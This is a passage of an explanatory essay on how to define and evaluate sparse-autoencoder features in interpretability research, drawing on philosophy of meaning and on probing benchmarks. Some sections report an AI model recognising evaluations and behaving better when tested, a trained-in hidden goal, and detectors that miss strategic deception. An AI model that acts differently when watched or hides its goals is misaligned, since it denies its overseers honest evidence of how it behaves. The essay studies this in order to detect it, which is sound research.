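A longer list can also hide structure that a shorter one would show. Smith imagines a model that represents coloured shapes by adding a direction for the colour to a direction for the shape. With three colours and three shapes, it uses six directions. A wide SAE might instead learn nine latents, one for each combination, such as "red circle" or "blue square". It would need only one active latent per coloured shape instead of two, and all nine labels could be accurate. With ten colours and ten shapes, it would need 100 latents to replace 20 directions. Smith compares this to a Borges character who gives every number its own name and so loses what makes a number system useful.

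Someone who holds the set view could compare the lengths of the two descriptions, whereas the role view depends on what the later layers use. If one part of the network responds to red regardless of shape, colour is a unit there. But a model that has to recognise stop signs might well use "red octagon" as a single unit, and then the combined latent would be right.

An experiment could help to decide. If the model really adds colour to shape, then

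$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{red circle}}-\mathbf{d}_{\text{blue circle}}=\mathbf{d}_{\text{red}}-\mathbf{d}_{\text{blue}}$$

A researcher could add this difference to the activations for a blue square and see whether the model then treats the square as red. If it does, the two circle latents contain a colour direction that also works for squares, which the researcher could not have learned from their labels. The experiment requires two latents and a guess about how they are related, but not a list of everything the model represents.

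### One curve, two features

Sometimes the network's architecture forces features to share a job. In a transformer with a single layer, a feature read from the end of the MLP block has an almost fixed effect on the output. When its activation $a$ doubles, so does the amount it adds to each token's logit. Take a model that reads weather reports and completes the phrase "The temperature that day was". For the words "mild" and "extreme",

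$$\frac{P(\text{mild})}{P(\text{extreme})}=e^{\,c+ad}$$

where $d$ is how much more the feature adds to the logit of "mild" than to that of "extreme" for each unit of activation, and $c$ collects everything else. As $a$ grows, this ratio can only rise or only fall. In real weather reports it should do both as the day gets warmer, first rising from freezing to pleasant and then falling towards a heatwave.

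A single feature for mildness could follow that curve, but it could not also make "hot" steadily more likely than "cold". With only one feature, the logarithms of both ratios would have to be straight-line functions of the same activation, so if one ratio rises steadily with temperature, the other can't reverse direction halfway. The model therefore needs at least two features to get all four words right.

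Suppose it uses U, which grows with temperature, and V, which starts only above 20 °C. Each unit of U adds 2 to the logarithm of the ratio, each unit of V subtracts 4, and the constant is −2. The table also shows a different pair, one for cold and one for heat. Each of these subtracts 2 per unit, with a constant of +2, and the result is the same:

| Temperature | U | V | Cold | Heat | P(mild) / P(extreme) |
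|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 10 °C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 20 °C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.4 |
| 30 °C | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 40 °C | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.14 |

U is baffling on its own, because it fires most strongly on heatwaves but makes the model more likely to write "mild". V looks clearer because it fires on hot days and promotes "extreme", but half of its effect only cancels U's. Their separate explanations don't add up to an explanation of the pair, so the features also fail the test of independent additivity. If the curve had more bends, more features would have to share it, and each would look less like a property of the weather and more like a way to fit one part of the curve.

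But the cold and heat features make sense individually, and they produce exactly the same probabilities as U and V. The example therefore shows only that correct features can be unreadable alone. It also shows a limit of the role view. U equals 2 − Cold + Heat, and V equals Heat, so apart from a constant, researchers could describe the same activations with either pair, and both accounts of what the features do would be accurate. One reason to prefer cold and heat is that at most one of them is active at a time, and this reason concerns the features as a set.

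The constraint applies only where a feature acts directly on the output. In a deeper model, later layers can give the effect of a single temperature feature almost any shape, and researchers would have to look at those layers to see how.

### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" often covers two things that philosophers distinguish. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call them vehicle and content. The vehicle is the part of the network that carries a representation, such as a neuron or a direction. The content is what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Here, "feature" means a candidate vehicle and "concept" means its content.

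The distinction narrows the disagreement to what determines a vehicle's content. Researchers can pick out a vehicle without knowing about any other, since the direction of latent 31,164,353, for example, is just a list of numbers. Williams and colleagues list several candidates for what determines content, including the inputs that activate the vehicle, the behaviour it produces and its relations to other vehicles. For the bridge latent, inputs and behaviour suggest the same content. For U, the inputs suggest heat but the effects suggest mildness, and only U's relation to V explains both.

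As with refusals, information that researchers can decode counts as a representation in this sense only if the model uses it. Williams and colleagues describe how this point changed research on whether language models have beliefs. In early studies, researchers could tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and one group called this information the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that a state counts as a belief only if it drives behaviour that fits its content. Later researchers responded by changing the activations to see whether the model's answers changed too.

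### Holism and the instability objection

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a word's meaning depends on other words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) sets out three positions. Atomists think each word's meaning is independent of every other word's. Molecularists think it depends on a few others, as "kill" depends on "cause" and "die". Holists think the meanings of all the words in a language are interdependent, so that a change in one changes all the rest. One argument for holism starts from the idea that a word's meaning lies in the inferences people make with it. "Squirrel" leads to "animal", "animal" to "koala" and "koala" to "Australia", and the chain has no obvious end.

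Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, the best-known critics of this view, object mainly that it makes meaning unstable. Suppose I believe that dogs are good pets and you don't. If all my beliefs about dogs help determine what I mean by "dog", then you and I mean different things by the word, and we aren't really disagreeing. I also couldn't change my mind about dogs, because my new belief would be about something else. The role view has a similar problem. If a feature's content depends on all its connections, then a little extra training anywhere in the model changes the content of every feature, and no label stays accurate from one version to the next.

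Holists usually reply that meanings can be similar without being identical. Fodor and Lepore answer that any two things are similar in some respect, so the holist has to say which respect matters. If the holist defines similarity as distance in a space of meanings, Fodor and Lepore ask who chose the dimensions and how anyone could compare two spaces with different dimensions.

Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, think that language models suggest an answer. A word's nearest neighbours matter, rather than its coordinates, because rotating the whole space changes the coordinates but not the distances. People can compare lists of neighbours across spaces of any size. In a model they built from a single novel by Gertrude Stein, the words closest to "know" include "understand", "see", "think" and "feel". When they added text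 to their models, they found that a word's stability was roughly proportional to how often and how consistently it was used in the texts, so a holistic system need not be chaotic.

This reply works less well for features. Two models of English both contain the word "know", so anyone can look up its neighbours in each. Latents in two dictionaries have no shared spelling to match them by, so researchers have to decide which ones correspond before they can compare their neighbours, and the neighbours are part of the evidence for that decision.

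Another reply helps the role view more. Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, argues that a moderate holist can reject instability altogether. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the *determinants* of meaning may all be interconnected without every change in them changing the meaning. Many patterns of use could give a word the same meaning, just as a loop counter still counts loops after a programmer rewrites the body of the loop. A role can be coarse enough to stay the same through small changes, but then someone has to say how coarse. Molecularists have had great trouble explaining in a principled way which of a word's connections belong to its meaning.

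Akeel Bilgrami, whose view the encyclopedia also discusses, suggests that context determines which beliefs matter. People hold very different beliefs about sugar, but only a few shared ones are relevant when someone offers them sugar for their coffee. Similarly, Smith's latents for noun number can mean "plural" within the agreement circuit even if they have a narrower or different role elsewhere.

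### Do SAE features count against holism?

Grindrod and colleagues have argued that language models embody a kind of holism, because they represent a word by its position relative to other words. SAEs seem to threaten this view, because if a model builds "king" out of separate features for *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, the word gets its meaning from its parts and not from its neighbours. Grindrod (2026) calls this the feature composition view and rejects it in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*.

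An SAE rebuilds activations by adding features together, but Grindrod argues that this doesn't make the features parts of a meaning. If someone printed each English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten vertical strips, they could rebuild all the words from the strips, and many strips would be interchangeable. But the strips would be parts of printed words and have no meaning themselves.

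The features themselves also look unsuitable as building blocks for meaning. Grindrod examines the word "growing" in the opening of *Moby-Dick*, where only four latents in a small model's dictionary are noticeably active. One is for forms of "grow", another for words ending in "-ing", a third for words that lead to "me" or "myself", and the last for verbs to do with the body. The latent for "grow" contributes nearly all of the word's core meaning, so the analysis hardly breaks that meaning down. Latents sampled at random from Gemma 2 2B include one for video compression standards and one for pilots' credentials, and neither is a plausible component of other meanings. This is evidence against the dictionaries that people have trained so far, but a network might still compose meanings from simple parts that a very wide SAE has merged, as the example of the coloured shapes shows.

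Grindrod concludes that features sit alongside words in one large network of similarities, so they do not undermine holism. This conclusion requires features to be countable. There is always another direction between any two, so if every direction were a feature, features would form a continuum instead of a network of separate nodes. Grindrod rejects this possibility on the intuition that we should not expect to find a third meaning halfway between a latent for salt and one for air conditioning.

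That is plausible for salt and air conditioning, but it is weak evidence about what the network does. For shades of colour or times of day, a model might use every direction between two features. Grindrod allows for some of this, since the meaning of a word like "tall" seems to vary continuously.

This holism also differs from the role view because Grindrod's network links similar things, while a circuit links causes to effects. A latent for questions about France might be an important cause of one for the word "Paris", and two latents with almost the same meaning might have no effect on each other. Even a complete map of similarities would therefore leave out what each feature does in the computation.

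### How much of the circuit does a test need?

A strong reply from supporters of the local view is that their tests already cover a feature's causes and effects. To tell a detector of Arabic letters from one that depends on grammar, they could test the feature on Persian, which uses nearly the same script, and on Arabic written in Latin letters. Goodfire's agents even group a neuron's firings by the circuits involved.

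Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) supports both sides. When a model reads a question about the colour of grass, two of its features fire on the idea of green. Their strongest examples look alike, and both directly promote words related to green. But when the researchers inhibited the first feature, the model answered "Red", and when they inhibited the second, it still answered "Green". The results differed because the first feature connects downstream to features for naming colours, including one for writing the word "green", while the second connects to features for hex codes, the six-character labels that programmers use for colours. The researchers therefore asked the model for the hex value of green and inhibited the second feature, and the answer changed from the code for green to the code for blue.

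They repeated this with ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the model's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates in each group by how likely each was to be that feature. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 from the strongest examples alone, 0.381 with each feature's main downstream connections added, and 0.355 with the words each feature promotes added too. In a group of four, the change from 0.457 to 0.355 would move the right feature from an average position of about 2.4 to 2.1, where guessing gives 2.5. The strongest examples were nearly useless here, though the researchers had chosen features whose examples looked alike. Adding the connections helped a little, but ten groups are too few to say how much.

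The final evidence in each group still came from changing one feature and reading the answer, which did not require knowing what any other feature represents. The downstream labels helped in choosing which question to ask. Without them, a researcher who had inhibited the hex feature on the grass question might reasonably have concluded that it did nothing. A test of one feature can therefore show what it does on a given prompt, but finding the right prompt may depend on knowing the circuit.

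How much of the circuit is enough depends on the task. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 MLP neurons, few enough for a person to go through, are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. But the same neuron may belong to other circuits, which a description of its role in agreement wouldn't cover.

Researchers also can't determine a feature's role from its connections alone. Anthropic points out that when features overlap in superposition, the weights between them overlap too, so many of the apparent connections will be interference even if the features are correct. The study of green features reduced this problem by ranking connections partly by how often the features are active together, which favours connections that matter on ordinary text.

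This approach also risks circularity, because the labels of downstream features mostly come from activating texts too. Networks have an advantage over languages here, because anyone can see which tokens went in and which came out. The colour-naming feature is one step away from a feature that promotes the word "green", so its role is easy to check. A loop counter might be many steps from either the input or the output, and researchers would probably have to work out most of the loop to recognise it.

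## The case for judging features by their use

Someone who wants to catch harmful requests to a chatbot needs a detector that works. They may not care whether its signal is a natural unit of the network or what else the network represents. Supporters of the use view would judge every feature this way, by setting a task whose result anyone can check and asking whether the feature helps more than simpler methods do.

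Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, gives the fullest statement of this view. In it, the company's mechanistic interpretability team explains why it stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, largely because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers derived a direction for this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAE features did no better than this simple direction. The researchers understood the model very incompletely, and Google DeepMind concludes that interpretability can be useful without deep understanding.

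But other concepts matter even here. If the direction also carried something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the 8% instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team raises this possibility and considers it unlikely in this case, but to rule it out, researchers would need to know what else the direction contains.

The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by how accurately and sparsely the SAEs reconstructed activations. In hindsight, it could not say what a lower but still nonzero error would let anyone do. It learned more from what it calls proxy tasks, which researchers can check on today's models to track progress towards a more distant goal.

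### Detecting harmful requests

One such task was to detect harmful intent in prompts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, reported the results in 2025. (Lewis Smith, the first author, also wrote the critique of the strong feature hypothesis.) The researchers trained detectors on the activations of a chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using about 4,000 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts looked harmful because they asked the model to perform an innocent task on a harmful text, such as counting its words. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new innocent instructions.

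They compared SAE latents with a linear probe, a classifier that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each coordinate of the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$:

$$s(\mathbf{x})=\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$$

Like the probe, a latent computes a weighted sum, but it sets low values to zero. The probe's weights $\mathbf{v}$ are fitted to the labels, while an SAE learns its weights without them, so a single latent is unlikely to beat a good probe on familiar prompts. Smith and colleagues expected latents to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector that uses a few clean concepts should have less opportunity to learn coincidental patterns in the training data.

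The linear probe outperformed the SAE latents instead. The researchers measured each detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (guessing gives 0.5). The probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit even the training prompts. Groups of about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

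Smith and colleagues also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ instead of on $\mathbf{x}$. Its AUC was 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The dictionary had lost information that mattered little on familiar prompts, so a researcher who tested only those would have thought the dictionary nearly complete for this purpose.

The team considered several explanations. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or the SAE might have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that even a perfect SAE might not have beaten the probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs find the right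 ones. Neel Nanda replied that such a large gap still suggested a failure to find the right concepts. He added that this was one of several failures that had changed his mind about SAEs.

### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison across 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they trained a classifier on only the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

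Trying many versions of a new method and reporting the best one can easily make the method look good. The researchers guarded against this with a test they call the "quiver of arrows". A hypothetical practitioner has five standard methods, picks whichever does best on validation examples, and applies it to new test examples. The practitioner then repeats the process with SAE probes added to the choices. If the probes are useful, the test scores should go up.

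With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score would fall slightly. SAE probes also didn't help on average when training examples were scarce or mostly from one class. In direct comparisons, they did worse than ordinary logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

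The choice of baseline made a large difference. When every probe read only the last token of a text, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When SAE probes could use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, but the baselines still read only the last token, SAE probes won 19.6% of the time on a sample of 60 datasets. Adding a baseline probe that learns which tokens to attend to reduced this to 8.7%. In a post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers write that promising results for SAEs disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

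### Newer comparisons

Results from 2026 mostly confirm that single latents make poor detectors of known concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) is especially informative because it uses artificial activations with known features. Probes for the 4,096 most common features had an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. A mismatch between human concepts and the network's own can't explain this gap, since the targets were the true features by construction. (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also compares SAEs with random baselines.)

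Networks trained on scientific data give similar results. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) studies the protein-structure model Boltz-1. A probe for strands, a common structure, had an F1 of 0.82, while the best single latent had 0.51. But a probe that used all the latents recovered about 97% of the ordinary probe's performance on such structures, so the dictionary had kept most of the information but spread it over many latents. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a probe predicted errors in a neutrino's estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, though no individual latent passed the validation tests for that task.

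The encoder may be part of the problem. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) repeated the comparison on eight text-classification datasets, and probes on SAE latents and on raw activations both scored 92.21. A method that finds the best sparse combination separately for each input, without a trained encoder, outperformed both. The paper also reports that linear probes fail on new combinations of familiar concepts, so their success with unfamiliar jailbreaks may not carry over to every kind of unfamiliar input.

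Simple methods also often outperform SAEs at changing a model's behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, discusses a benchmark for controlling which language a model writes in. Directions computed from average differences in raw activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for directions computed from SAE latents. But the two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole difference.

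A high interpretability score is also a weak guide to which SAEs will steer a model well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs and compared their interpretability scores with how well their features steered a model. The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.30, so in a random pair of SAEs, the one with the higher interpretability score also steered better about 65% of the time. When the researchers selected features that strongly affected the model's next-token predictions, steering improved considerably but no longer correlated with interpretability.

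### Discovering concepts and acting on them

All of these tests begin with a concept that someone has already chosen. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this explains most of the negative results. To detect basketball players or make a model talk about a bridge, a researcher has to specify the concept first. In discovery, the researcher is trying to find out which concept is relevant, and it may turn out to be a familiar one.

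One example is studying what makes people click on a headline. Researchers train an SAE on vectors that represent the headlines, select latents that predict the number of clicks, and have a language model describe each latent. Each description becomes a hypothesis. In tests, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as topic models or prompting a language model, and raters found them more helpful.

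An incomplete and unreliable dictionary can be good enough for generating hypotheses because researchers can check each hypothesis without it. Suppose a latent suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks. The researchers can label every headline for whether it mentions a protest and compare the clicks directly. This comparison is sound even if the latent fires on only half of the protest headlines, which would make it a poor detector. If the dictionary has no latent for another important concept, the researchers miss a discovery, but the result about protests still stands as a correlation. They need to check each hypothesis on new data, though, because even if none of 10,000 latents were related to clicks, about 500 would pass a test at the 5% level.

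The same approach can reveal how a model works. In one experiment that Peng, Movva and colleagues describe, a model wrote a rhyming couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began that line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. Researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model. They needed a precise feature to notice the plan, since one for animals in general would have been much less informative. But they didn't need features for everything else in the model.

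The Boltz-1 results fit this division well. Probes were better at detecting known structures, but a companion study found latents for functional patterns that SwissProt, a standard protein database, doesn't list. Google DeepMind similarly calls SAEs powerful for discovery but recommends a purpose-built dataset when researchers already know what to study. It notes one exception, that SAEs seem better for detecting personal information, though not on English text alone.

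The advantage in discovery may be partly convenience. Smith and colleagues used a latent for question marks to discover that all the questions in their training data were harmless. They fixed the data, which probably helped the linear probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find similar flaws in their own datasets, but then found the same flaws by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and looking at what activated it.

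The division also leaves out a case that Marks considers especially important, in which researchers know the concept but have no data that isolates it. Suppose a classifier guesses people's occupations from their biographies and relies on gender, and gender and occupation go together in all the available examples. A probe trained on those examples can't learn to separate the two. A researcher with an SAE could find the latents labelled as gender and remove them. Deleting gendered words also worked well on Marks's task, so the task is weak evidence for SAEs. But it still shows that some uses depend heavily on labels and completeness. If the researcher misses some of the gender information, because a latent is mislabelled or because gender is spread across latents for other things, the classifier can still use it.

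### When a feature works for the wrong reason

A feature can succeed at a task even though its label is wrong. These single latents come from the study of 113 datasets:

| Task | Description of the latent | AUC | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise places in Italy | Names of researchers and scientific authors | 0.989 | The description is wrong |
| Recognise the phrase "living room" | Mentions of living rooms | 0.99 | The AUC is 0.64 on French translations |
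| Tell AI text from human text | Full stops and other punctuation | 0.82 | The AI texts more often ended in a full stop |
| Judge whether a sentence is grammatical | Ungrammatical text | 0.76 | Many of the dataset's own labels seem wrong |

Someone who only wanted to recognise Italian places could use the first latent and ignore its description, but they would be badly misled if they trusted the description and used the latent to look for scientists. The "living room" latent has a reasonable description and an excellent score on a task that tested it only in English, but it doesn't fire on the French phrase at all.

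The grammar example shows that a task can also make a feature look worse than it is. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority judgment differed from the dataset's label on 25% of them. On sentences with apparently wrong labels, the latent matched the models' judgment more often than a logistic regression did. The latent's AUC of 0.76 therefore partly reflects errors in the labels.

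Changing a model's behaviour doesn't prove that an explanation is correct either. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a direction with two components. One varies with the concept but has no connection to the output, while the other can affect the output but is normally inactive. Replacing the activation along this direction carries the signal from the first component into the second, which changes the model's answer through a route the model doesn't ordinarily use.

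Conversely, a real feature can fail a test of usefulness. The model may have a second pathway that takes over when researchers remove the feature, so nothing changes. Or the task may call for a slightly different concept. A commenter on the harmful-intent results imagines a general whose foreign troops have their own idea of honour. Learning their idea would help the general predict what they will do, but it may not help much in getting them to behave honourably by the general's standards. Similarly, a latent for the model's own version of harmful intent might do badly on a human benchmark but predict the model's refusals well. The commenter suggests testing SAEs on predictions of that kind.

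The same information can help with one task and hinder another. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that researchers strengthen signals of language identity to control which language a model writes in, but remove them to search for documents by meaning across languages. Neither result shows whether the model has a feature for French.

### Trusting a label outside the task

The use view is therefore most convincing when a feature is used for the same job it was tested on. It gives much less reason to trust the feature's label for other jobs. Google DeepMind warns of a related problem with proxy tasks, where a lie detector that responds only to explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the weakness. A researcher would have to test the detector on lies without such statements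 and on such statements without lies, much as supporters of the local view test a description on near misses.

A 2026 forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects more broadly that if interpretability methods have to beat simple baselines on a metric, the work that survives will be whatever scored well, which may not be what produced understanding. According to the post, newer tools, including natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, can fail by both standards. The linear probe for harmful intent illustrates this worry because it was nearly perfect but did not show whether the model has a single concept of harm or the probe had combined many.

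Google DeepMind answers that a task can itself test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and challenged other teams to find it. This is closer to what people want from interpretability than classifying headlines, though the teams had access to the training data, and Marks says that an ordinary semantic search of that data was a good baseline. The researchers also knew the goal, so they could check the teams' answers. An auditor who finds one hidden goal in an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is another. If the dictionary has no latent for a second goal, that is weak evidence that none exists, unless the auditor has some idea of what the dictionary leaves out.

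## Is there one full set of concepts to know?

An auditor who worries that a dictionary leaves out some of a network's concepts assumes that the network has one definite set of them. If it does, a partial dictionary may already contain some of that set, and researchers can try to find out which latents belong to it. If no such set exists, nobody should wait for it before judging a feature.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members don't break down into smaller units). They concluded that SAEs don't find such a set, though they are unsure whether one exists.

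### Stitching one dictionary to another

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. A latent that appears only in a wide SAE might carry information that a narrow one missed, or it might describe in finer detail something the narrow one already covered. To find out, the researchers moved latents from one SAE into another and measured the reconstruction error, a procedure they call stitching:

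1. For each latent in the wider SAE, they find the most similar decoder direction in the narrower one.
2. If the cosine similarity is below 0.7, they class the latent as novel and add it to the narrower SAE.
3. If the similarity is higher, adding the latent would usually represent the same information twice. They therefore remove the similar latents from the narrower SAE and put the new one in their place. Where several latents on each side resemble one another, they swap the whole group.

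For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents has a latent for the phrase "make sure". The closest directions in the SAE with 768 latents have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. When the "make sure" latent is active, the narrower SAE's squared error is 0.59 higher than when it is inactive, while the wider SAE's is only 0.29 higher. Adding all the novel latents to the narrower SAE reduced its error by almost 10%.

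The narrow dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but this is no evidence against a single full set. If such a set existed, larger dictionaries would presumably find more of it. The swapped latents are more of a problem for the idea of a full set, because some resembled several narrow latents at once, as a latent for blue squares would resemble both "blue" and "square". The wider dictionaries had combined old entries into new ones, as well as adding entries and dividing broad ones into narrower ones.

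### Taking "Einstein" apart

To study the combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the first one's dictionary. This meta-SAE never sees the language model's activations. Its training data are the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE, and it learns to rebuild each direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ from 2,304 "meta-latents" with directions $\mathbf{e}_j$:

$$\mathbf{d}_i\approx\mathbf{c}+m_{i,1}\mathbf{e}_1+m_{i,2}\mathbf{e}_2+\dots+m_{i,2304}\mathbf{e}_{2304}$$

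On average, only about four of the coefficients $m_{i,j}$ are nonzero. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposes into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The latent for Android decomposes into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To test whether such decompositions are meaningful, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

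The meta-latents also resemble the latents of ordinary SAEs of about the same size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. The entries in a large dictionary are therefore partly combinations of entries in a small one, which gives reason to doubt that a larger dictionary's entries are more basic.

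However, the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Being a famous German scientist doesn't distinguish Einstein from Max Planck, and the information that does may be in the other 45%. The training settings might also have produced the combinations. While the width of these SAEs grew 128-fold, their L0 stayed between 35 and 44. Combined latents such as "blue square" let an SAE describe more with the same number of active latents. The experiment shows that many latents in these dictionaries are not atomic, but the network might still have atomic units that the SAEs combined.

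### Training the same SAE twice

A more direct test of uniqueness is to train an SAE again from a different random starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with two SAEs of 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They paired the latents one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

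Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs from different training runs and found that one pair shared only 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents still had good descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865, well above the average of 0.72. A researcher who tested only this latent would have had no reason to suspect that it might be missing from another run.

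Other comparisons show much more agreement. Leask and colleagues report that 94% of latents had a match in another GPT-2 SAE of the same size. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated that, averaged across latents, a similar direction appears in another run about 75% of the time. Peng and colleagues, whose atomic theory assumes that a single set exists, ran a similar check on embedding models.

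| Study | Model | Type of SAE | Width | Latents with a match in another run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 | ReLU | 768 to 98,304 | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | TopK | 16,384 | 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | TopK | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | TopK | 131,072 | 30% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini Embedding 2 | TopK | 512 | 92% |
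| Peng and colleagues | Gemini Embedding 2 | TopK | 4,096 | 87% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini Embedding 2 | TopK | 32,768 | 54% |

All of these studies use a threshold of 0.7, but their matching rules differ, so small differences between rows mean little. Width clearly matters, and so does the type of SAE. At nearly the same L0, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 10% of TopK latents almost never reappeared, compared with 0.3% of ReLU latents. But the ReLU SAE explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the TopK SAE. A researcher can therefore get more agreement by accepting a worse reconstruction.

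Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that researchers are too pessimistic about whether SAEs trained with different random seeds learn the same features. They report a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. This is an average cosine similarity between paired latents, so it doesn't mean that 80% of latents recur. If 60% matched perfectly and the other 40% had a similarity of 0.5, the average would also be 0.80.

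On artificial data with 16 true features, TopK SAEs recovered the features with an average similarity of 0.97, but the researchers had set the number of latents and the number active at once to match the data. Song and colleagues also rely on a theorem that guarantees two such dictionaries will agree if the data include a particular set of $k\binom{F}{k}^2$ examples. For 16,384 latents with 32 active at once, that is about $10^{200}$. Dictionaries may well agree with far less data, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

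### What differs between runs

A latent that doesn't reappear might be an accident of training, or the second SAE might have divided the same region of activation space differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. About 52% of their latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. The unstable latents together span a smaller space than the stable ones, and the unstable latents of one SAE lie mostly in the same space as those of another.

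SAEs trained with different seeds can learn different latents when several features lie in one plane. The plane is easy to find, but many sets of directions within it reconstruct the activations about equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the latents in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Because this experiment had a true set of features, it shows that differences between seeds can't prove that no true set exists.

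In GPT-2, the unstable latents also matter less. They fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, versus 0.44% for the stable ones. Removing unstable latents did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents tend to mention word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, and GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone. Even after 10 billion tokens of training, about 8% of latents were still unstable. This instability is much milder than in Llama 3 8B, but the GPT-2 dictionary is also much smaller, with 16,384 latents.

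Agreement between runs is also weak evidence that the latents are the network's own units. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. It finds essentially the same directions every time on the same data, but few researchers would call them the network's concepts.

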